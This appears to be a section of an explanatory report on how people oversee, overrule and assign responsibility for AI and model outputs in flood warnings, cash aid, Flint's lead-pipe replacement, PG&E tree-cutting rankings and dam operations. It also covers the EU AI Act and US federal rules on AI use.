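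The district was also badly prepared. Its command team had no duty rota, so who answered the pagers was a matter of chance. The team had poor mobile reception and never got an accurate picture of the whole valley, partly because most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz. The head of the district, who was responsible for the response, was with the team for only about an hour. According to the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, the prosecutors concluded that from 21:00 the district urgently needed to call for an evacuation. The district did so two hours later, and the strip it recommended clearing was too narrow.

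Many people did not respond even when a warning reached them. Firefighters described residents who stood ankle-deep in water and refused to leave. Some of those who died had gone back to save their belongings, and many older people were apparently asleep when the water came.

Better forecasts would have helped, but the agency concluded that nobody could have predicted a 10-metre peak from the available data. Debris blocked the bridges and held back the water, adding 2 to 3 metres to the peak. The clearest failure was that the district had no action ready for a much lower flood. A forecast of 5 metres was reason enough to open shelters, fully staff the command team and wake people near the river. It might not have justified evacuating the whole valley, and the prosecutors found that the forecasts had not required this in the morning. Their expert thought that by the time the scale of the flood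 was clear, a mass evacuation could no longer succeed and might have caused more deaths. Officials who wait until they are certain may therefore be too late to do anything useful.

False alarms may have played a small part too. On 13 July the European Flood Awareness System sent the state agency a flash flood notice for the area that includes the Ahr, one of nine notices about the agency's rivers within five days. Berkler and colleagues explain that the agency treated these notices as one source among many. The European forecasts were coarser than the agency's own, came only twice a day, and had a history of false alarms and missed floods.

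The prosecutors closed the case in April 2024 without bringing charges. To convict someone for failing to act, they would have had to prove that the right action would almost certainly have saved particular people, not just that it would have lowered the risk. The cost-loss rule requires no such proof. If an earlier warning had a one-in-three chance of saving 30 people, it would save ten on average, which is a strong reason to send it. The *FAQ* of the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz, the chief prosecutor's office that upheld the decision, explains that the office was not judging the general quality of the emergency response.

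### Cash before the flood in Kogi

GiveDirectly is a charity that sends money directly to people in poverty. In 2024, it planned its response to floods in Kogi, Nigeria, months in advance because it wanted to pay people before the water peaked. *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (GiveDirectly, 2025) describes how the charity chose six wards containing 53 communities, using past flood data from Google, measures of wealth and advice from Nigeria's hydrological agency.

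People registered by dialling a short code on a basic phone. About 38,000 did so in two weeks, but only 18,000 said they lived in the six wards. Call-centre staff rang these people and asked questions that a resident could answer, such as the name of a local clan leader. Field staff then checked about 8,000 people in person, including those the call centre had not reached, and confirmed 4,600 as eligible.

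To decide when to pay, GiveDirectly worked with flood specialists at JBA Global Resilience, who turned forecasts from Google's AI-based Flood Hub into maps of the land that would flood. The trigger, agreed in advance, was a forecast that 20% of a community's area would flood. Staff checked the forecasts daily against residents' reports about the water. GiveDirectly believes these reports caught early floods that the AI might have missed.

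Between 29 August and 6 October, 3,250 people received $105 each. The flood peaked on 21 October, at least 15 days after they received the money. Some built bamboo rafts to keep food and crops dry, and others moved children and older relatives to higher ground. Because people had registered in advance, GiveDirectly could release funds in under 48 hours, according to the podcast Digital Humanitarian.

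In two wards, however, GiveDirectly had paused payments to sort out problems with people's identities. It paid the remaining 1,400 recipients on 24 October, three days after the peak. By the dates in GiveDirectly's article, about 30% of recipients were paid too late to prepare, although the article's opening summary puts all 4,600 payments before the peak.

Identity checks have a purpose, since impostors were a risk and swindlers were charging residents fake registration fees. But if one in 20 of the 1,400 people was an impostor, paying everyone on time would have misdirected about 7,400 dollars, while holding the payments left 1,330 genuine recipients without the money at the flood peak. On those figures paying first looks better, although a charity known for paying without checks would soon attract more impostors. The best solution is to finish the checks before the flood season, when a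 delay harms nobody.

GiveDirectly's results are encouraging but provide little evidence about the value of paying early. Recipients reported that their weekly incomes had more than doubled and that the share facing food shortages had fallen from 97% to 7%. But there was no comparison group, and the recipients also got a second payment of 210 dollars to help them recover. The flood still reduced farm output for 63% of them and damaged the homes of 51%.

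A randomised evaluation in northeast Nigeria in 2022 provides better evidence. The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports that households that received cash before the flood took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping than households paid afterwards. The difference may be larger than normal because the later payments arrived about two months behind schedule, as the organisation's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* acknowledges. Researchers surveyed the households only about a month after those late payments. The trial therefore compared early cash with very late cash, though aid after a flood is often late.

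Kogi was also an easy test of the forecasts. GiveDirectly had picked some of the most flood-prone places in the state, and all 53 communities flooded, so the trigger could not have raised a false alarm. A false alarm did occur in Mozambique in March 2023, when GiveDirectly sent 225 dollars each to 4,183 people because Google's forecasts predicted dangerous river levels during Cyclone Freddy. The severe flood missed their villages and hit others nearby, where nobody had registered.

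GiveDirectly calls its approach "no regrets", because money helps people in extreme poverty whether or not a flood comes, and 90% of these recipients had lived through a significant flood in the previous year. Under the cost-loss rule, a false alarm wastes only part of *C*, so the charity can reasonably act at a lower probability than a council that puts up barriers. But this reasoning leaves out the people who went without in the villages that flooded, where GiveDirectly could not spend the roughly 940,000 dollars it had already paid out. It has since concluded that it needs to register people over a larger area and use more than one kind of forecast.

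### Communicating warnings made with AI

Most work on AI for disaster warnings concerns detection and forecasting. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a non-binding technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, divides an early warning system into four elements: information about the risk, continuous monitoring and forecasting, reliable ways to send warnings, and clear instructions on how to respond. It reviews 27 examples of AI in disaster management and finds none in which AI helps send warnings or give instructions.

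That finding is slightly too strong, because one of the 27 is a decision support system that automatically translates warnings into local languages. It may also be out of date, because it relies on a survey of research published between 2018 and 2021, before today's language models. ITU's *AI for communications* (2023) contains almost the same text and relies on the same survey.

Translation is one of the more promising uses of AI, because people may ignore a warning in a language they don't use at home. During an earlier project in Nigeria, GiveDirectly hired staff who spoke Egbura Koto, an uncommon language. One woman said she had not believed in the payments until someone called her in that language. A small charity cannot hire speakers of every language, and AI could translate into some of those its staff don't speak. But ITU warns that accurate translation is difficult, and an overseer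 who doesn't speak the language cannot tell whether "stay away from the quay" has become "stay at the quay". Ostrey's council could have native speakers approve a set of standard messages before the flood season and let the system fill in only the street, depth and time.

For alerts, ITU recommends the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that lets an agency send the same warning by text message, radio, television, siren and app. It also advises agencies to use several of these channels at once and maintain backups. Agencies that replace an older method with AI should work out how to explain the uncertainties this introduces. In Ostrey, a useful message might read: "There is a 1 in 4 chance that Quay Road will flood by 6 a.m., up to knee height. Move your car now and sleep upstairs." The probability lets people judge the risk for themselves, and the instructions help those who would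 not know how to act on it.

For decision support, ITU advises agencies to share information with each other in real time and tailor it to each user. The Ahr command team needed this because each municipality had its own radio channels, which the team could not listen to. Residents can supply some of the missing information. UNESCO's chatbot for East Africa collects their photos and reports of damage, uses AI to sort them for the authorities, and answers questions about shelters and food. Its developers gathered feedback from 150 people in Rwanda during a pilot. ITU recommends testing every such tool with its users.

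However good the AI behind them is, phone messages can't reach people without access to a phone. In a 2016 survey, about 85% of people in rural Kogi owned or could use a mobile phone, and GiveDirectly acknowledges that those without access are likely to be the most vulnerable. Networks also fail in the disasters that people most need to hear about. During the 2021 flood, damage to power and mobile networks cut off the data from more than half of the 42 river gauges in the Eifel, and a chatbot that relied on those networks would have failed too. A town therefore still needs sirens, and volunteers who know which households to warn in person.

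## Ranked lists in infrastructure planning

Unlike the hydrologist, Ostrey's engineers have all winter to judge the model's results. They can walk the streets, put a camera down a suspect pipe and argue about the ranking. But a drain the model ranked 400th may not fail for ten years, and by then the supplier will have replaced the model and the engineers who used it may have retired.

A ranked list can also become the plan without anyone deciding that it should. The engineers copy the top 20 drains into the budget request, the contractor orders pipe for them, and the roads department schedules the street closures. By spring, an engineer who wants to move a drain from 25th place to 5th has to get all three revised, and has to justify the change better than anyone justified the original list.

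Flint, Michigan, stopped using a ranked list in 2018 and returned to it in 2019. The list's record is easier to judge than most, because crews could see what a pipe was made of once they dug it up.

### How the Flint model chose where to dig

In April 2014 Flint began taking its water from the Flint River, and officials failed to treat the water against corrosion. Lead leached into the drinking water from service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main. The city started replacing its lead and galvanised steel lines in 2016, but nobody knew which homes had them. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes the surviving records as more than 100,000 index cards and a set of hand-marked maps. Crews and inspectors found lead or galvanised steel at about a quarter of the homes they checked where the records listed only copper.

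Abernethy and colleagues built a model that estimates each home's chance of having a hazardous line. Its first stage combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The trees use the home's age, value and location, along with the old records and water test results. The second stage adjusts for the neighbourhood. If crews had dug at only two homes in a voting precinct and found lead at both, this stage would pull the precinct's estimate towards the city average.

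The first digs were not representative of the rest of the city. Officials had chosen homes in only three neighbourhoods, all homes where they expected lead, and 96% of the first 171 digs found it. In November 2016 the model's developers estimated that between 20,600 and 37,100 lines needed replacing. The final count was about 13,000, though the programme covered only homes with a recent water account.

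To get a fairer sample, the researchers persuaded the city to use hydrovac trucks, which expose a pipe with a jet of water and a vacuum hose for as little as $250. Replacing a line cost $5,000, and a full dig that found only copper cost $2,500. If *p* is the chance that a line is hazardous, inspecting it first saves money on average when:

250 < (1 − p) × 2,500

This holds whenever *p* is below 90%. The researchers' method therefore sends replacement crews to the homes with the highest *p*, but picks homes for inspection at random, with more weight on those where the result is hard to predict, so that each inspection also improves the next round of estimates. In simulations, the homes selected for inspection had a risk of around 70%.

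The model correctly classified 91.6% of the 1,606 homes held back for testing. It missed about 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. The paper swaps these two error rates in one place, but only the order given here fits its overall accuracy. The test homes were ones that crews had already visited, so they had more lead than the city as a whole.

### What happened in 2018

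At the end of 2017 Flint hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the programme. The first two rows of the table use figures from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The third row is the result of subtracting those figures from the totals in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020).

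| Period | Homes checked | Lines replaced | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% |
| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| From then to October 2020 | about 6,740 | about 1,940 | 29% |

AECOM's team included no one from the previous team. Eric Schwartz, who helped make the model, sent the project manager, Alan Wong, five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply. Wong told Route Fifty that the firm had only a heat map of the city, while Schwartz said the researchers had offered a score for every address. In a sworn statement reported by Bridge Michigan, Wong doubted that any algorithm could reliably predict what old buried pipes were made of. An appendix to the statement contained a map based on the model's predictions.

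The mayor, Karen Weaver, also wanted work in every ward, and later wanted crews to check every house on the blocks they visited. Between January and August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, they dug at 163 homes and found lead at 156.

The hit rate would have fallen in 2018 even with good management, because earlier crews had already worked in the areas with the most lead. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews eventually dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead lines and capped another 1,380. Subtracting the work done through 2017 leaves about 23,100 addresses, of which 23% to 29% had hazardous lines, depending on whether the capped ones count. Crews choosing homes at random in 2018 should therefore have had a hit rate in that range. The actual rate was 15%,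 so having fewer lead lines left to find explains much of the fall but not all of it.

The model's makers wrote the main comparison of the two approaches, *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020). It lists the five precincts where crews dug most in 2018. Multiplying the digs in each by the model's predicted hit rate gives a total of about 300 hazardous lines, but the crews found only about 130. In three of the precincts with the highest predictions, they dug at only 74 homes and found lead at nearly all of them. The model therefore ranked these areas correctly, although its probabilities for the low-risk ones were too high, and the city needed the ranking to decide where to dig first.

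Webb and colleagues also put the average cost of a replacement, in dollars, at:

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

where *r* is the hit rate. This gives about $6,300 for the work through 2017 and $22,000 for 2018. The second figure is too high, because until the middle of 2018 AECOM's crews often used hydrovac trucks, at $300 or less per inspection, where the formula assumes $3,000 for every dig that finds no lead.

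The high hit rate before 2018 was not entirely due to the model either. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that the model had less influence on which homes received replacements than on which ones crews inspected. Officials already knew that older districts had more lead, and they had started there. The comparison is between two ways of running a programme, with different managers, goals and digging methods, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the model.

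One of the makers' forecasts was consistent with the state's later count. In a court filing around the end of 2018, Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Crews later replaced about 3,800 lines and capped 1,380, or roughly 5,200 in all. A few months after the filing, Schwartz estimated 2,000 to 2,500, which was too low unless it covered fewer homes.

### Every home, or the likeliest first

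Flint's leaders were in command in that they had authority over the model's use, but judged by lead found per dig, they used it badly. Their error was the reverse of automation bias, since they disregarded a model that had mostly been right. However, the hit rate counts a dig that finds copper as a failure, even though the family in the house may have spent four years wondering about their water. Weaver told Route Fifty that residents complained when crews worked on a neighbour's house and skipped theirs, and Wong thought people would not trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe.

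They had some reason not to rely on the model. If it missed 3% of hazardous lines across the city, following it would have left lead at about 390 homes. Flint's own records were no safer to rely on. In 2020 the city wanted to skip some 180 homes in two neighbourhoods because it believed they were too new to have lead pipes, although the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them. The court noted that crews had already dug at eight homes there and replaced the lines at three.

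Hydrovac inspections could also be wrong. In 2018 crews found lead in some lines that had looked like copper through the small hole, and Weaver switched to full excavation. Full excavation was slower and more expensive, which makes the programme look worse in a cost comparison, but it told residents more reliably whether their lines contained lead.

Wanting to check every home is a good reason to dig everywhere, but crews still have to choose where to dig first. If they visit all 32,000 addresses, the order doesn't affect the number of wasted digs, but it does affect how long people live with lead pipes. Making 3,000 of the replacements a year earlier would have spared 3,000 households a year of that risk, while families with copper pipes would only have waited longer to learn that they had copper. Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*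 reports that Schwartz supported checking every line on these terms.

Doing whole blocks at once may save crews time. Abernethy and colleagues left out of their simulations the time crews spend moving between homes, and a crew that skips a house may have to come back for it. This would justify finishing one block in the Fifth Ward before starting the next, but it cannot explain why the Second Ward had more than seven times as many digs.

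The harm from the delay is harder to estimate. Michigan EGLE's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026) states that lead in Flint's water has tested below the federal action level since July 2016. This is only partly reassuring, because the action level applies to the 90th percentile of samples, so one sampled home in ten can exceed it. The court also found that the city had not sampled enough high-risk homes in three testing periods in 2019 and 2020.

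The model came back into use because residents and campaign groups had already sued the city and could enforce a settlement. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* describes a February 2019 agreement between the parties to put up to 5,200 of the addresses most likely to have lead first, with monthly progress reports. The list the court approved in March had about 4,000 addresses. With limited exceptions, crews had to finish it before digging anywhere else, but they still had to check the remaining homes afterwards. The court held in its 2020 order that the likelihood of finding lead determines only how urgent a dig is, and refused to let the city skip the two newer neighbourhoods.

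Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate nearly returned to its earlier level in 2019. The 29% in the table is consistent with this, because it also includes homes that crews reached after the priority list. The hit rate will fall towards the end of any programme that checks everyone. Flint removed its last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, after spending roughly $140 million.

### PG&E's three rankings

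Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian power company, went bankrupt in 2019 after several catastrophic wildfires. It began cutting trees further back from its power lines than the rules required, and it ranked the lines by wildfire risk. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), found in *Resolution M-4852* (2021) that less than 5% of this work in 2020 was on the 20 riskiest lines.

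Under the ranking that PG&E supplied in September 2020, 3.2% of the work was done on the 20 riskiest lines. Those 20 lines were 2.9% of the 696 ranked. If the lines were of similar length, crews choosing lines at random would have done about as much work on the riskiest 20.

PG&E had more than one ranking, so this was not simply a case of people ignoring a model. The CPUC Wildfire Safety Division's *Audit of PG&E’s Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program in 2020* (2021) compares three rankings that the company submitted within five months. The line ranked first in September was 63rd in the other two, and the line ranked second fell to 184th and then 180th. The December ranking used an equally weighted average of scores for wildfire, capacity, reliability, preventive power cuts and safety. The auditors thought the safety scale ran in the opposite direction from the other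 four.

Averaging scores can hide the most important risk. A line that scores 10 for wildfire and 2 on each of the other four measures averages 3.6, so it ranks below a line that scores 4 on all five. Nobody on the crew would see that the choice of weights had moved the line with the higher wildfire score down the list.

CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022) records three reasons that PG&E later gave the regulator for its choice of work. Crews had unfinished jobs from 2019, the averaged ranking was not mainly about wildfire, and the company's target was to do 50% of the work on the riskiest 50% of lines. A company that chose lines at random would meet that target on average.

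The regulator put PG&E under closer supervision in April 2021. Every 90 days, the company had to list its planned work, explain anything that did not put the riskiest lines first, and have a senior officer confirm that crews had followed the ranking. PG&E set a new target of doing 80% of the work in the riskiest 20% of line segments, and reached 98% in 2021. The recorded exceptions included leftover work, promises to communities, and segments where vegetation had started fires that year. One high-risk segment was missing from the plan because of a mix-up over its name, and checking only the work on the plan would not have revealed the mistake.

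The 98% figure shows that crews followed the ranking, but not that fires became less likely. The regulator's staff noted that PG&E had not compared its modelled risk before and after the 2021 work. A crew that trims a tree never learns whether the branch would have started a fire, whereas a crew in Flint could see at once whether it had found lead.

According to the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*, the closer supervision ended in December 2022. The following year PG&E replaced the whole tree-cutting programme because, according to its *Powerline Safety Settings and Continued Focus on Tree Work* (2023), settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault had reduced risk more. By the company's own figures, reportable ignitions in high-risk areas fell by more than 68% in 2022 on lines with these settings. It had taken about four years to learn that another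 measure worked better, which a ranking of lines for tree-cutting could not have shown.

### Plans drafted by AI

Generative AI could affect an earlier stage of planning, when a community decides which projects to consider. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has tested it for hazard mitigation plans, in which communities set out the hazards they face and how they intend to reduce the damage. According to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*, the aim is to help communities produce effective plans that meet the agency's requirements.

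The pilot has not yet provided useful evidence about oversight. When the Department of Homeland Security reported on its three generative AI pilots in 2024, FedScoop described FEMA's as apparently still at a preliminary stage, and published measurements of the drafts' accuracy are hard to find. A useful trial would have some towns list their hazards and projects before seeing a draft and others list theirs afterwards. If the second group's plans resembled one another much more closely than the first group's did, the software would probably be setting the towns' priorities.

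### How to review a ranking

Nobody can judge a ranking without knowing its purpose. Flint's leaders wanted to remove lead quickly, check every home and treat the wards alike, but never settled which goal took priority. Ostrey's council faces a similar choice. Suppose one drain has a 40% chance of failing in the next ten years and would flood a car park, doing 20,000 euros of damage. Another has a 10% chance and would flood the clinic, doing 500,000 euros of damage. The first drain is in worse condition, but the second has a higher expected loss, at 50,000 euros compared with 8,000. Before the engineers see the results, the council should write down whether the list ranks drains by condition or by expected loss, along with any weights.

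Crews can check the top of the list by recording the condition of each drain they replace. For the rest, the engineers need random checks, like the inspections that gave the Flint researchers a fairer sample. Ostrey could send a camera down 30 drains each year, chosen at random from the 580 it isn't rebuilding. If 5% of those 580 were as bad as the top 20, the engineers would have nearly an 80% chance of finding at least one. If they found none, they could be fairly confident that the share was below 10%, but that could still mean more than 50 bad drains, so one year without finding any would not be enough to show that the model's ranking is reliable.

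Residents can also do some of the checking. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes a public map of the known or predicted pipe material at each address in Flint. With a similar map, an Ostrey resident whose street floods every November could look up the street's drain and ask why it ranks 500th.

Engineers should also log their reasons for departing from the list, as PG&E had to. Ostrey's engineers should write a line about every drain they select, so that the list doesn't become the default. The log can then make up for some of the slow feedback. Suppose the engineers swap five drains a year, each time promoting one that the model ranked lower. A camera inspection of both drains in each pair would show which is in worse condition, without waiting for either to fail. If the engineers had picked the worse drain in 20 of the 30 pairs after six years,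 the chance of doing at least that well by tossing a coin would be only about 5%, and the council would have fair evidence that the engineers' changes improve the list.

That test works only if the objective is to find the drains in the worst condition. If the council cares more about the clinic, the engineers have to compare expected damage, which a camera cannot measure. Every few years the council should also ask whether rebuilding drains is still the best use of the money. PG&E, for example, spent two years getting its tree-cutting into the right order and then replaced the programme.

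## Legal authority and responsibility for departing from a model

Ostrey's engineers may swap drains on the model's list because the council allows it. The duty hydrologist's position is less clear. The town's emergency plan, which is older than its flood model, requires people to leave the low streets when the river passes 2.5 metres at the upstream gauge. The model might schedule an evacuation message when the gauge reads 1.9 metres, or estimate only a 4% chance of a flood when the gauge has passed 2.5 metres.

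A hydrologist needs a recognised right to overrule the model when they distrust it, as on the first night, and to follow it against the plan when they trust it, as on the second. A cancel button provides neither right. If these rights are not in writing, an inquiry can fault the hydrologist for ignoring whichever of the model or the plan turned out to be right.

### The right to overrule in the EU's AI Act

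The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, supports the first of these rights, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duties of the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
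- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum intervention window. A person may also be able to override an output without having their employer's permission to do so. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses this by requiring the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If Ostrey's mayor insisted on approving every cancellation but never answered the phone at night, the town would fail in its duty even if the supplier had met its own.

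Article 26 also creates a duty for those in command. Users must suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions. But neither article gives anyone the second right, which is to follow a model when it conflicts with an older rule. Users' duties under other laws remain in force, so the hydrologist would still have to get the emergency plan changed.

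The Act doesn't expressly require users to exercise oversight. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło calls this an essential defect, but argues that the duty follows indirectly because users must obey the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. In his view, human-in-command oversight might meet Article 14's requirement that a person be able to stop a system, if the aim is to correct its future behaviour. It isn't enough for overriding irreversible results, because a person must be able to examine each of those before it takes effect.

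Ostrey's ten-minute delay would pass that test if the hydrologist is awake, but an earthquake alert that reaches phones within seconds would fail it. Wojdyło accepts that some systems may have to become slower to allow real human oversight. That is reasonable for an exam-monitoring system that expels students, but not for a warning that is useless after ten seconds. The words "appropriate and proportionate" offer a better solution, since oversight that makes a warning arrive too late is hard to call proportionate. Courts have not tested either reading because these parts of the Act do not apply yet.

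### Whether a flood model is high-risk

For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers included these systems because a failure could endanger people on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*.

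In July 2026 the EU clarified the term in order to narrow it. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider determines this purpose, and systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not qualify (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

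The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, interpret the category narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and one that only informs or supports people does not count. The user must also be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate directive, so the same system falls outside the category when another organisation uses it, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out.

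The table applies the draft to several systems. The second, third and fifth rows are the Commission's examples. Each "yes" assumes that the user is a critical entity.

| System | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flood warnings to Ostrey's residents | Probably not | Flood warning is not on the list of services |
| Water-level data linked to lock management for road traffic | Yes | The system directly protects road infrastructure |
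| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | The system is a safety component in water supply |
| Ranking of storm drains for replacement | Unclear | The draft treats maintenance in two ways |
| Forecasts of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the grid's safety |

A wrong flood forecast could therefore kill people in Ostrey without the model counting as high-risk. The same model might count as high-risk if the road authority used it to protect a bridge. A separate entry in the Act covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, so the model could also qualify if it were used to choose which street the fire brigade should reach first. The boundary is also odd for dams. An AI system that opens spillway gates would probably be high-risk at a designated company's hydroelectric dam, but the infrastructure category does not obviously cover a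 dam that only holds back floods.

Planning models are harder to classify. The draft counts a system as having a safety function if it detects maintenance needs that, if neglected, could directly endanger the infrastructure and people. Yet its examples exclude predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines because other safeguards work independently. Ostrey's engineers would have to determine whether anything else would prevent harm if the model left a bad drain off the list. If nothing would, the ranking is closer to the draft's description of a safety function than to the excluded examples.

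The European Commission's reasoning about power grids addresses false alarms but not missed outages. Its page *Critical Infrastructure* excludes a system that warns a control room of likely outages, partly because a wrong warning creates no outage. But operators who have come to rely on the warnings may stop looking for trouble when no warning arrives, and the exclusion removes the legal duty to guard against this.

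The guidelines are not binding and may change. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had still not adopted a final version on 20 November. The article also notes that under the draft, putting a person in the decision process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, so an agency cannot avoid the oversight rules by claiming that it already has oversight.

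The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in infrastructure to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private water company that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting these duties, but a town that installs the same model at that time would have to comply in less than three years.

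The amended Act also calls for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to local public authorities. Until then, and for any system outside the high-risk category, Ostrey's council will have to write the hydrologist's authority into its own rules.

### The American test

US federal policy starts from how much a decision depends on the model. According to the legal briefing *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the White House budget office's 2025 memo M-25-21 defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure.

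Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor its performance and give people meaningful opportunities to intervene, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. They can waive some of these controls but must disclose the waivers. Agencies must also train staff and stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review.

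This test suits hazard forecasts better than the European one because it can cover models that only give advice and don't control equipment. At the National Hurricane Center, a specialist who weighs a dozen models could argue that no single one is the principal basis for the official forecast. That argument would be much weaker if the centre started each track forecast from a formula dominated by one AI model. The test also gives agencies a reason to describe a model as one input among many, even when staff almost always follow it.

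The memo binds only federal agencies, so it would cover a flood model at a federal dam but not one that an American town or a private power company bought.

### Permission to use a forecast at Lake Mendocino

Dam engineers have long worked under written limits on their judgement. An operating manual typically sets how much water a reservoir may hold at each time of year and when engineers must release the rest. People downstream rely on those limits, and an engineer who ignores them may have to justify the decision in court. In two well-known disputes over forecasts and manuals, the forecasts came from conventional weather and river models, but AI forecasts would raise the same questions.

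Lake Mendocino, in northern California, stores drinking water and protects the Russian River valley from floods. Its US Army Corps of Engineers manual required operators to keep space empty in winter, even when no storm was expected. After a large storm in December 2012, they released water as the manual required, and the region needed that water in the drought that followed.

Researchers and water managers proposed forecast-informed reservoir operations, in which operators would keep some of the extra water when forecasts showed no major storm and release it before one arrived. Even with better forecasts, operators needed the Corps to approve a major deviation, a formal exception to the manual that allowed them to store up to 11,650 acre-feet more than the winter limit.

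In the dry winter of 2019–20 the change saved more than 11,000 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres), leaving the reservoir with some 19% more water than it would otherwise have held. A dry winter is good evidence of the benefit to water supply but a weak test of the added flood risk, which depends on whether operators can release the extra water before a major storm.

The exception gave operators the right to follow a forecast over an older rule, up to a set limit. They could act on the forecast without having to defend a breach of the manual each time, and the Corps could judge the limit in advance instead of after a flood. Ostrey's council could similarly let the hydrologist wait for one more forecast after the river passes 2.5 metres, but not once it passes 3 metres.

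### Two rulings on Wivenhoe Dam

Wivenhoe Dam is upstream of Brisbane in Queensland, Australia. In January 2011, after days of heavy rain, its engineers made large releases to protect the dam, and the Brisbane River flooded thousands of properties. The engineers had followed a series of strategies that put different weight on keeping rural bridges open, protecting the city and protecting the dam. Their manual required them to use predicted lake levels and the best available forecasts of rainfall and river flow to choose between these strategies.

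Flood victims brought a class action in New South Wales against the state of Queensland and two state-owned water companies, SunWater and the dam's owner, Seqwater. In November 2019 the trial judge, Robert Beech-Jones, found that the engineers had been negligent because they relied too heavily on rain that had already fallen and too little on forecasts, and failed to release enough water early on. He assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state.

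SunWater and the state agreed to pay A$440 million. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal unanimously ruled in its favour, holding that the claimants had not established negligence for which Seqwater was liable. An important issue was a Queensland law that protects professionals whose conduct a significant number of respected peers widely accept as competent.

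The appeal did not establish that the engineers had chosen the best releases, since a competent decision can still turn out worse than another. The disagreement over decisions made in a few days lasted ten years, and experienced judges with all the records and plenty of time reached different conclusions about how an engineer should have used an uncertain forecast. An overseer on a night shift can therefore hardly be sure of making the right decision.

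Releasing water early would also have been risky. If engineers act on a forecast and the rain falls elsewhere, they may flood bridges and farms for nothing. A rule that only requires them to "consider the forecast" leaves them to decide how much flooding to risk now to prevent more later, and a court may judge that decision knowing where the rain fell.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how blame for a complex system's failure can fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control. Elish compares the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside with the way a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

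One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed their mistakes, although the misleading panel and poor training had made those mistakes more likely.

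The Uber crash in 2018 had a similar outcome. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that a phone had been a distraction for much of the trip, but Uber was responsible for the monotonous job and the late warning. An operator who is partly at fault is still a moral crumple zone if they bear more of the blame than their share of control justifies.

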